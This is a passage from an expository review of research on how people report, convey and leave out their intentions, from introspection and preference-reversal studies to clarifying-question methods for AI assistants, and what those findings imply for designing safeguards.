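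The result also surprised specialists. The experimenters described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people gave the highest prediction, 0.80. Designers who believe that users don't know what drives their choices may also be underestimating users' self-knowledge.

The study shows that people can say how much each item on a list mattered to them, but it leaves open whether they would have mentioned the items unprompted. This limit is important because people giving instructions to software usually start without a list. Participants spent 100 rounds looking at the same nine attributes, and the experimenters then gave them the list and asked them to rate each one. Nobody had to remember that traffic mattered, or think of something missing from the table, such as the distance to a parent's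 house. Before the ratings, participants described their choices in their own words, but the article does not analyse those answers.

Accuracy also varied widely from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The experimenters collected many measures that might have explained the difference, including questionnaires about how self-reflective people thought they were, but none predicted it. A system therefore can't identify which users' reports are reliable by asking users how well they know themselves.

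These findings are compatible with the stocking study. A tenant may know that size mattered most to them but not know that they also favour whichever home appears on the right. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when a cause is both noticeable and plausible, as the size of a home is. They did not expect people to report causes more accurately than a well-informed observer could, and the newer evidence goes against that expectation.

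### Answers that depend on the question

All these experiments assume that there is a fact about the person's choice for the report to match. Research on preference reversals suggests that sometimes there is no such fact until someone asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles like these:

- **The safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
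- **The long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often took the safe bet when they had to choose one, but usually asked more for the long shot when they had to put a price on each. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

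When people put a higher price on a long shot than on a safe bet but then choose the safe bet, it is hard to explain their answers as reports of a fixed preference. Somebody who values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $4 should choose the long shot. A common explanation is that the type of question affects what people pay attention to. Prices are in dollars, so naming one makes people think about the $16 prize, while choosing makes them think about how likely they are to win.

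The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from careless experiments, and in 1979 they published an attempt to eliminate them. Participants might not have thought carefully because nothing was at stake, or they might have asked for high prices out of habit, as sellers do when they expect to haggle. Grether and Plott paid some participants according to their answers, using a procedure that rewards honesty. A participant names the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least that price, the participant sells for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, they play the gamble. Naming a false price can only make them miss a good sale or accept a bad one. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common with real money.

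People may still have a true preference that one of the questions distorts. If they overprice long shots, for example, their choices would be the better guide. That may be true of many reversals, but a designer would need a reason beyond the answers themselves to trust choices over prices. An assistant that learned from a user's choices could reach the opposite conclusion from one that learned from the user's prices, even though the user had answered both questions honestly.

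Schilbach's (2020) lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* covers Nisbett and Wilson alongside research on "coherent arbitrariness". In the best-known example, the social security number experiment, people offered arbitrary amounts for chocolate and wine, but still offered more for the better of two wines. So they could rank similar goods sensibly without having a settled idea of what any of them was worth.

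"Inaccessible" and "malleable" describe different problems. A shopper may be unaware that an item's position influenced their choice, so the real reason is inaccessible to them. Someone who has never considered what a gamble is worth may have no price in mind, so their intent is indeterminate until a question prompts them to settle on one, which makes it malleable. More careful introspection might help the shopper, but it can't retrieve a price that the gambler hasn't yet formed. Some preferences are already settled before anyone asks, such as preferring $5 to $4. Preferences seem most open to influence when the thing is unfamiliar and the answer has to be a number.

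### Which self-reports a safeguard can use

An assistant helping a tenant rent a flat can normally trust the tenant to say which flat they have just chosen. None of these experiments showed people to be wrong about what they were choosing at the time, and the choice blindness studies assume they are right. Nisbett and Wilson warn that accuracy falls with time, as people forget what was in front of them and substitute plausible reasons. The assistant should therefore record the decision when the tenant makes it rather than try to reconstruct it a week later.

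The tenant can probably also say how much size, rent and noise matter if they have compared several flats and the assistant lists the features. The evidence comes from low-stakes choices laid out in tables, and accuracy was clearly lower for films than for homes. The assistant could check the tenant's ratings against their choices and ask about any large disagreement.

The assistant should give little weight to the tenant's assurance that the order of the listings made no difference. People are poor judges of influences that seem too trivial to matter, and the assistant can check more reliably whether the order had an effect by shuffling the list.

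If an assistant asks a tenant for the most they would pay for a balcony, it should treat the figure as provisional. A tenant who has rented in the area for years may have a firm answer, but a newcomer may come up with one on the spot, and give a different one if the assistant first mentions a higher rent. The assistant could check the answer by offering a choice between two real flats, one with a balcony and one without. If the choice conflicts with the figure, the assistant should tell the tenant before it signs anything.

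Buterin's claim that users lack easy access to their own intent is therefore true of only some parts of intent. People often can't say what influenced them, and they may have no fixed idea of what something new is worth to them. But they generally know what they have just chosen, and they can know a good deal about what mattered to them in choosing it.

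## Experiments on how well people convey and read intentions

People are a natural standard for judging how well software infers intent, because a colleague who is asked for help knows the language, the office and probably the speaker. Psychologists have studied whether speakers can tell when they have been understood, and how observers decide what somebody else meant to do.

### Speakers who think they are clear

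"Angela shot the man with the gun" has two meanings, because either Angela or the man may have the gun. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say sentences like this to a listener while trying to convey one of the meanings. The speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood.

*Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, an article by Schonwlad in the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, describes an experiment with 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. Each speaker read 12 sentences with ambiguous grammar and four with an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The experimenters had warned the speakers about the ambiguity, but they still thought their intonation would make the meaning clear. They believed they had been understood 72 per cent of the time. Listeners misunderstood 39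 per cent of the sentences, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Together, these figures imply that listeners misunderstood 39 of every 100 sentences, and that speakers thought 18 of those 39 had been understood. Of the 61 sentences that listeners understood, speakers thought only about seven had been misunderstood. So about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought had been understood were in fact misunderstood. Schonwlad's article gives this share as nearly half, but its figure of 46 per cent fits the other figures only if it is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought had been understood.

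Keysar and Henly chose sentences that were easy to misunderstand, so the 39 per cent rate of misunderstanding is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, where context would usually make the meaning clear. The more important result is that speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous and still underestimated how often they would be misunderstood.

Listeners can't be relied on to notice misunderstandings either. In the Chicago study they were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment with ambiguous Chinese phrases. Listeners chose the intended meaning 44 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70 per cent, and listeners thought it was 85. The researchers then played recordings to 120 Americans who did not know Chinese and gave them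 the possible meanings in English. The Americans also overestimated how much they had understood.

Familiarity can make people overestimate their understanding even more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers did this more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because Spanish is similar to Italian and that made them more confident.

Typing removes intonation. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) had students send a partner short statements on everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic, and predict how often the partner would recognise the tone. Those who typed expected nearly 80 per cent accuracy, but their partners were right only a little over half the time, which is close to guessing. Those who spoke made much the same prediction, and their partners were right about three-quarters of the time. The students who typed had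 apparently not allowed for the missing intonation. An irritated user who types "great, just delete it all then" may likewise hear the sarcasm so clearly that they don't realise an assistant could take it as an instruction.

### Why the speaker is a poor judge

Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. In an unpublished experiment from 1990, people tapped the rhythm of a familiar song on a table and estimated whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. Listeners rarely named the song, and did so far less often than the tappers had estimated.

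A writer who rereads a request is in the tapper's position. They know what they meant, so they fill any gaps in the words without noticing, and they can't tell by rereading whether the request would be clear to someone else.

Knowing the intended meaning does not fully explain why speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Keysar and Henly also tested 37 overhearers, who learned the intended meaning and then listened to recordings of the pairs. Although they knew as much as the speakers, they estimated that listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly below the true figure of 61. Keysar suggests that the effort of getting a meaning across gives speakers an illusion of control, like that of lottery players who think picking the numbers improves their chances. This explanation fits the finding that speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word, where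 intonation obviously could not help. It fits the e-mail results less well, because the senders had no intonation to rely on. Knowing the meaning and the illusion of control probably both contribute.

The person who writes a request is the wrong person to judge whether it is clear, which helps explain why users don't fully express their intent. A diner who forgot to mention a seven o'clock deadline may feel that "dinner with my parents" was enough. If an assistant asks whether the request is clear, the user will confidently say yes. An assistant that restates the plan in its own words gives the user something to compare with what they meant.

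### Side effects that people call intentional

People rely heavily on what someone did to infer that person's attitudes, even when the person had little choice. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with large samples from many laboratories. In one, 7,197 people read an essay about the death penalty and learned that its writer had been told which side to argue. Their estimates of the writer's own support for the death penalty, on a 15-point scale, averaged 10.98 when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against. Someone reading a log of an employee's purchases could make the same mistake by treating purchases the manager requested as evidence of what the employee wanted.

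A different pattern appears when observers know exactly what a person's attitude was. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is identical except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

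In the story where the chairman harms the environment, 82 per cent of participants said he did so intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally in the story where it benefits. In both stories, he foresees the effect without aiming for it and expresses the same indifference.

Knobe tried a military version with another 42 people, in case the result depended on how people think about corporations. In one story, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other the lieutenant sends them out of it. The harmful effect was called intentional by 77 per cent of people, and the helpful one by 30 per cent. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful agent 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe proposed that this difference might explain why people are more likely to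 call the harmful effects intentional.

The effect has held up unusually well. *Many Labs 2* replicated only about half of the 28 findings it tested, but found this one somewhat stronger than in the original study. Its 7,982 participants rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. The difference was statistically significant in about 95 per cent of the separate samples. FORRT's replication record, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists a second successful replication from the same year.

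This pattern is not universal, though. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, used a similar story about an agricultural policy, replacing the chief executive with a village high chief where that suited local custom. Samples from the United States, South Korea and Latin America showed the usual pattern, some of them only weakly. In a Samoan village it reversed, and people more often said that the chief had helped the environment intentionally than harmed it intentionally. Participants in Vanuatu leaned the same way, but that result could have been chance. Several samples were tiny, two of them with only 16 or 17 people, but the Samoan sample had 73. The follow-up experiments suggest that the reversal may be related to how people see someone of high status.

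### Bias or part of the concept

Philosophers disagree about whether the outcome distorts people's judgments or is part of what "intentionally" means. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman favour the first view. They argue that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman, so the moral judgment affects how people speak and not the concept itself. Knobe replied in 2004, arguing that moral considerations do play a role in the concept.

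Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. People may see the environmental damage as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and treat knowingly accepting a cost as intentional. In one of his examples, a man orders the largest drink in a shop and doesn't care that its price has gone up by a dollar. People readily say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, even though there is nothing blameworthy about paying it. They are much less ready to say he intentionally got the souvenir cup that came with the drink, although he doesn't care about that either.

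Some of the evidence counts against a simple explanation based on anger. Robbins and colleagues cite studies that found the effect in four-year-olds and in people whose brain injuries impair their emotional responses. Other studies found it when people were asked what the agent knew, believed or wanted. That result fits the view that moral judgment runs through all our thinking about minds. But it also makes the bias explanation more attractive, since it would be odd if the chairman's knowledge of something depended on whether it was bad. Machery's account seems the most plausible for everyday cases like fees, but the dispute remains open.

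The designer of a safeguard largely doesn't need to know which theory is right, because under any of them, observers asked "Was it intentional?" give different answers about the same state of mind. One chairman knew the environment would be harmed and the other knew it would be helped, and both were willing to accept the outcome.

### Sorting conduct into the law's categories

Jurors have to distinguish between guilty states of mind. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped most American states' criminal law, divides these into four. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can tell them apart. The study used 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm. Each story had five versions, one for each guilty state and one in which John is blameless. In one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash.

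Researchers gave each of 201 people the legal definitions and 30 stories, and asked which definition best fitted John in each story. Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

| John's state of mind | What it means in the planks story | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | He wants the cyclists to crash | 78% |
| Knowing | He has another aim but is practically certain they will crash | 50% |
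| Reckless | He is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it | 40% |
| Negligent | He carelessly fails to notice the risk | 48% |
| Blameless | He is as careful as he can be, and it happens anyway | 88% |

Nine criminal law professors sorted all 150 versions with 84 per cent accuracy, so the stories contained the information needed to sort them. Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved. They assigned the most to purposeful harm and the least to blameless harm, as the code assumes, but treated knowing and reckless harm almost alike. Ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those the reckless John received the harsher punishment. Showing people the definitions did not help.

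This matters in court, especially in homicide cases, where the distinction can greatly change a sentence. Justia's *Why Can't Jurors Distinguish "Knowing" From "Reckless" Misconduct?* (2012) blames ambiguity in the law rather than jurors' thinking. That explanation has some merit, because the code doesn't say whether "practically certain" means 99 per cent or 90, and Shen and colleagues sometimes signalled recklessness with the words "very likely". They also admit that some of their reckless versions emphasise John's choice to take the risk, which may have made him seem worse.

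Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, studied the problem again with more than 1,600 new participants. Small changes in wording made recklessness significantly easier to recognise, but recklessness and knowledge were still the hardest mental states to identify. Participants also still punished the two alike, so difficulty recognising them is only part of the problem. Many people apparently see little moral difference between being nearly sure of causing harm and knowingly taking a serious risk of it.

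*Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, reports that knowing and reckless states differed in brain scans. If that result holds, there is a real difference between the two states in the person acting, and observers are missing it.

Ginther and colleagues also describe a 2012 study that used a scenario in which an employer sends a worker to do an emergency repair and the worker is electrocuted. In the reckless version, 35 per cent of participants said the employer had acted intentionally, even when the employer had estimated the risk at only 3 per cent.

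How researchers present the cases also affects what people notice. In earlier experiments by Paul Robinson and John Darley, people punished knowing acts more than reckless ones, but they had read every version of each story together, which made the differences obvious. Shen and colleagues showed each person only one version, as a trial would. Their task was still much easier than a juror's, because the story stated what was in John's mind, whereas no witness can testify that a defendant was "aware of a substantial risk". The 40 and 50 per cent figures therefore measure how well people classify a state of mind that has been described to them, not how well they can find out what it was.

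### Human judgments as training labels

To train a model to recognise unintended actions, developers can pay people to read logs and label each action as intended or unintended. The model learns to reproduce these labels, and developers may also use them as the ground truth for measuring its accuracy.

Suppose two users ask a coding assistant to make a website faster. The assistant warns each of them that the change will also affect how the site stores customer data, and each replies, "I don't care, just make it fast." The first change exposes the data, and the second makes it more secure. Labellers who judge as Knobe's participants did will mark the exposure as intended and the security improvement as unintended. A safeguard trained on those labels to stop unintended actions would tend to allow the exposure and flag the security improvement. A system trained on the same labels to detect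 malicious users could mistake a careless user for a saboteur. None of these experiments asked people to label software logs, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Common checks on label quality would not reveal this problem. Agreement between labellers would not rule it out, since 82 per cent of Knobe's participants agreed that the chairman caused the harm intentionally. Labellers' confidence is also a poor guide if, like the listeners, they feel just as sure when they are wrong. A better check, based on Knobe's method, is to give different labellers two versions of a log that differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. If the two groups' answers differ, the labels partly measure the outcome.

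Errors in the labels also distort classifiers' scores. The people in Shen and colleagues' sorting task saw equal numbers of each mental state, so they were right about 61 per cent of the time overall. A perfect classifier scored against one such person's answers would appear wrong about 39 per cent of the time, and a worse one that had learned the same mistakes would score higher. A majority vote among several labellers removes only the errors they don't share.

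Developers could avoid the word "intentional" and ask narrower questions, such as whether the user knew about the effect and whether they would have gone ahead without it. This should only partly help, because judgments about knowledge and desire show the same asymmetry. Asking the user soon after the action would be better where possible, because in the study of rental homes, people described their own priorities more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

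### How courts manage

Courts have convicted and acquitted people for centuries with no better access to their minds than this. Jurors infer a defendant's state of mind mostly from the act and its circumstances, and legal rules limit how much depends on inferring it exactly.

The Model Penal Code ranks degrees of fault, and proof of a higher degree satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a crime requires recklessness, proof that the defendant acted knowingly or purposefully is also enough, so a jury that can't decide between knowledge and recklessness can still convict. The jury has to tell the two apart only when the difference separates one crime from another, as it can in homicide. A safeguard could work the same way. Before letting an assistant erase a backup, it might require evidence that the user at least knew the backup would be erased, without trying to work out whether they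 wanted that or merely accepted it.

The burden of proof determines in advance which error to prefer when the evidence is inconclusive. Prosecutors must prove the mental state beyond reasonable doubt, which allows some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. A bank makes a similar choice when it weighs false blocks against misses.

Presumptions can fill a gap in the evidence, but they are risky. Judges used to tell juries that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. In 1979 the United States Supreme Court ruled this instruction unconstitutional in a homicide case, because jurors could have thought it relieved the prosecution of its burden of proving intent. Software that treats every click on "Approve" as consent to whatever follows makes much the same presumption, and users usually have no chance to rebut it.

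For some offences, such as drunk driving, prosecutors don't have to prove intent. Shen and colleagues note that these strict liability crimes usually reflect policy decisions. The equivalent in software is a fixed rule, such as a daily limit on transfers, which applies whatever the user intends.

Courts also have advantages over a safeguard. They judge after the event, can spend months on one case, and hear from witnesses whom both sides can question. A wallet's safeguard has to act within seconds, before the money moves, and often the only person available to explain the transaction is the user who has just pressed the button.

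## Studies of what people leave out when they ask software for something

Software usually starts from one short request. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how much of what people want is missing from their requests, and how much of that a listener can recover by asking questions. Early studies took place at library desks and command lines. More recent ones involve AI assistants, which accept almost any wording and will attempt almost any task.

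### Four versions of a question

People who ask a librarian for help have to describe something they don't know. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians at specialist libraries about how they work out what a visitor wants. He describes four forms that a need for information can take:

- The visceral need is the actual, unexpressed one. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person could not put into words.
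- The conscious need is a mental description of the problem, which would come out as a rambling statement.
- The formalised need is a clear question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as the person presents it, reworded to fit what they think the library can supply.

The librarian usually hears the compromised version of a question first. For example, an engineer worried about a footbridge that sways in the wind might ask for a particular handbook on steel. A skilled librarian finds out about the bridge before planning a search. This can take several exchanges even when the topic is narrow. One librarian had to rule out spring and soldered terminals before learning that a visitor interested in "contact terminals" meant the wrapped kind.

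Taylor also observed that the kind of answer people will accept often changes during the conversation, so he treated an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, not as a command.

The four levels are a useful description, but they don't come from measurement. Taylor credits them to earlier writing, including his own, and says that no quantitative data on these conversations existed. The levels suggest why a clearly worded request can mislead a system. An engineer's request for a named handbook looks more definite than a rambling account of a swaying bridge, but it may be further from what the engineer needs.

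### The vocabulary problem

People who know exactly which action they want still tend to choose different words for it. Someone who wants to get rid of a file might type "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computing. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18 for commands. If a designer's word is no better than anyone else's, new users will fail to guess it at least 82 per cent of the time.

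Accepting more words for each command helped less than designers had hoped. With 20 synonyms, the chance of a match rose to only about 80 per cent. Synonyms also created a new problem, because people used the same word for different things. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 per cent of the time.

Language models can largely recognize when different words mean the same request, treating "erase" and "trash" alike without a list of synonyms. A larger vocabulary doesn't help when people use the same words for different requests. One user who says "clear my inbox" wants to archive everything, and another wants to delete it.

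People talking to each other avoid the problem by settling on shared terms. In Brennan's experiments, pairs of people who could not see each other arranged matching sets of picture cards. When the cards showed several fish, a pair might agree on "the rainbow fish". Later, with only one fish left, "fish" would have been enough, but people still used the agreed term about half the time.

People adopt a computer's terms too. In one experiment, users typed questions to a simulated database program, which sometimes answered in different words. If a user asked about a "college" and the program's answer called it a "school", the user switched to "school" 37 per cent of the time. If the program first asked whether by "college" the user meant "school", the figure was 94 per cent.

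Shared terms make later requests easier to interpret, but they are weaker evidence of what the user originally had in mind. People may adopt a computer's terms because they expect it to be inflexible and want to avoid errors, which is one explanation Brennan mentions. If so, the adopted word expresses a compromised need in Taylor's sense, and a system that treats it as agreement may be mistaking a repetition of its own suggestion for the user's view.

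### The gulf of envisioning

People choose between "erase" and "trash" after they have decided what to do, but Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that people often turn to language models before they have decided. In a standard model of how people use computers, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out the actions, carries them out and checks the result. Designers of ordinary software could mostly take the intention for granted, because a user who clicks "Bold" has already formed it. But a user with only a goal can type "Write a toast for my friend's retirement" into a chatbot and get back a finished speech.

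The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a user's goal and a prompt that anticipates what a good result needs. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps. Users may not have worked out what the task involves, such as which points to keep when shortening two pages to one. They may not know how to word the instruction. They may also have no clear expectation of the result, which makes it hard to judge.

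Safeguards that rely on a user's approval can be less reliable when the user hasn't worked out what they want. Someone who had planned a toast with a joke and a mention of golf would notice if the golf was missing, but someone who typed only the goal has no plan to compare the speech with. They may sincerely approve it, but their approval is little evidence that it matches what they would have wanted after some thought.

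The usual remedy is to let users read a first draft, see what is wrong with it and ask for another. Subramonyam and colleagues accept this but warn that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small improvements to it instead of considering something different. They cite a study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who first rearranged and handled the objects produced work that experts judged more original.

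Their paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure how often any of the gaps occurs. They also acknowledge that stating only the goal is often enough, because many people just want an adequate toast.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that people work out what they want by looking at results. Shankar and colleagues observed nine professionals setting up automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants graded some of its answers as good or bad and chose criteria for a good answer. A tool called EvalGen then looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

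Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but could discover those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

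Hashtags caused similar trouble. If a tweet contained "#Nike", some participants did not know whether they wanted the model to list Nike. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Among those with firm views, one wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the hash sign.

Criteria drift probably covers several different things. Participants who had never thought about hashtags had no definite intent until seeing the tweets prompted them to decide. Someone who added a rule on seeing an obviously bad answer may have held that standard all along without stating it. Those who relaxed "all" to "most" may have been lowering their standards to suit what the model could do.

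*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some themes in people's evaluation criteria became less common once they had seen outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models asked to write criteria also tended to base them on the outputs in front of them. The researchers could not tell how far people were discovering what they wanted and how far they were reacting to a particular batch of outputs. One way to find out would be to show the same person a different batch and see whether they arrived at the same criteria.

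A study of nine people working on one task for up to 40 minutes cannot show how common drift is. But if drift is common, it affects any safeguard that learns from a user's own approvals, because the user may apply different standards in the first ten approvals than in the last ten. Asking users to label actions themselves avoids the errors of outside observers, but the labels may still be inconsistent.

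### How interactive systems treat intent

Designers therefore have to decide what to assume about details that users leave open. Ram and colleagues examined what designers had assumed in practice, reviewing 198 papers published between 2016 and 2026 on systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They compared the systems on six aspects of intent, which they call facets.

| Facet | What it records | Possible values |
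|---|---|---|
| Grain | How specific the intent is | An end result, a particular operation, or exact movements |
| Gap | What the design assumes about missing details | The user doesn't mind, has an unstated answer, or hasn't decided |
| Commitment | How firmly the user is assumed to want it | A desire or an intention |
| Explicitness | How the user conveys it | Stated, or left for the system to infer |
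| Provenance | Who determines it | The user, the system, or both |
| Temporal scope | How long the system keeps it | For one turn, with fading influence, or until someone changes it |

Commitment was the most neglected aspect of intent. Almost none of the systems distinguished tentative preferences from firm commitments, and they acted on whatever the user communicated. A drawing program of this kind would treat "maybe something bluer?" the same as "make it blue". That does little harm in a drawing, where the user can undo the change, but the same design would be dangerous in a program that sends money.

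Ram and colleagues point out that a system's confidence about what a user wants is separate from the user's commitment to it. For example, an assistant might infer with high confidence that a traveller is considering the Tuesday flight but has not decided to take it. It should then show the flight without booking it. Better recognition of the traveller's words would not change this, because the system has already interpreted them correctly.

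The review also found that systems usually respond to any kind of gap by producing something and asking the user to react. They offer several options to a user who hasn't decided, fill in a default for one who doesn't mind, and propose an interpretation for one who has an unstated answer. This can help because people can often recognise what they cannot describe, but it works badly when the user has a definite answer that the options don't include.

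Ram and colleagues observe that an undecided user would have formed a different intent if given different options. They cite research in which users came to believe that a system's suggestion had been their own idea, and found that few systems record who contributed what. Without such a record, asking users later may not establish whose idea it was, since people in the choice blindness experiments sometimes gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

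The result about commitment may not apply to all software. Ram and colleagues excluded systems for monitoring, configuration and operational control, where many safeguards operate. A bank that lets customers save a payment as a draft and authorise it later already separates a tentative plan from a decision.

### Hidden or unfinished intent

In their position paper *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about how developers train AI assistants. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep while it floods the room. Jo and colleagues argue that training methods treat intent as "latent but stable", meaning that it is hidden from the assistant but already complete in the user's head, so the assistant only has to extract it.

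*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), published two months later, takes this approach. Its agent asks a question only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the "latent user goal" and help it use its tools. This is sensible if the user already has a goal, but Jo and colleagues think that people often begin with an abstract aim and make it concrete as they work. Someone who asks for an essay may not yet have an argument, and would normally find one while making an outline. An assistant that writes the whole essay at once makes decisions about the argument before the user knows there are any to make.

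When people leave things out of a request, they may have to spend more time revising the result than the software saved them, or they may feel satisfied with a result that doesn't serve their longer-term aims. The first draft can also anchor their thinking, so that they never consider a better alternative.

Jo and colleagues tried two methods meant to improve collaboration, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, in conversations about writing, education and personal advice to show that neither solves the problem. CollabLLM often delivered polished text before the user had engaged with the main decisions. STaR-GATE tended to delay help by asking generic questions. The researchers selected these conversations and did not count failures, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

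A defender of current methods could reply that assuming stable intent is a useful simplification. The assumption nearly holds for someone booking a train home, who would be irritated by questions about the deeper purpose of the journey. Jo and colleagues allow for such cases by proposing that an assistant first identify the kind of task and how far the user has got with it. The assistant would then carry out the request if the user has settled the important questions, and help them think those questions through if not.

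The proposal's weak point is that the assistant must infer the user's stage from the same limited signals. Taylor's library visitors showed that a precise request can come from someone whose need is still vague. Past requests may not help much either. Jo and colleagues observe that unformed intent is most likely in unfamiliar tasks, for which the assistant has little history to consult.

### What a clarifying question is worth

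An assistant that could ask about everything would exhaust its user, so it needs a way to choose its questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard idea from decision theory, which values a question by how much its answer should improve the outcome:

V(a | h) = E over answers o [ max over outcomes y of E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max over outcomes y of E(U(y) | h)

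Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is a possible answer, y is a possible output from the assistant, and U(y) is how much the user would value that output. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first half is the value of the best output the assistant could choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second half is the value of the best output it could choose without asking.

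Suppose an assistant can book dinner for 6:30 or 8:00, and estimates a 0.3 chance that one of the guests has a train to catch. If a guest does, the early table is worth 10 points to the user and the late one nothing. If not, the late table is worth 10 and the early one 6.

- Without asking, the early table has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, and the late table has 0.7 × 10 = 7. The assistant should book the early one.
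- After asking, it can book the right table in either case, for a value of 10.

Asking about the train is worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 points. Asking which of four similar tables the user would like is worth nothing, because no answer would improve the booking. The formula leaves out the burden of interrupting the user. If an interruption took away 3 points, the assistant should not ask about the train either.

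The value of asking about a missing detail also depends on what the result is for. Asking what the table is made of may seem pointless when a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast, but it might be the most important question if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

Like the training methods that Jo and colleagues criticise, the formula treats the user's preferences as fixed, so an answer tells the assistant what U is without changing it. When intent is indeterminate, as with the restaurant deposit, asking the user about a preference helps to form it. The question may still be worth asking, but calculating its value with the formula requires a further assumption about which of the possible resulting preferences should count.

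### Learning to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues tested the idea using requests whose missing details they knew exactly. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between one and 15 from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A second model played the user. It had access to the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. After the conversation, the assistant wrote its own description, and a judge counted how many of the hidden details it contained.

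They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of hidden details it recovered. It made many attempts at each request, and training reinforced the questions it asked in the more successful ones. The results below come from 78 photographs not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail, with a patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% |

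When the assistant asked no questions, training made almost no difference and recovery stayed near 14 per cent, so the assistant had not simply become better at guessing. Even when allowed one question for every hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered only 13 percentage points more than it did by guessing, so a system may ask many questions and still learn very little.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so it needs a correct answer to exist in advance.

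The trained assistants were worse at judging when to stop asking questions. When Pranav M R and colleagues let them decide how many to ask, the assistants stopped too soon, and average recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. Recovery also fell when simulated users might lose patience, from 78 to 69 per cent for one assistant.

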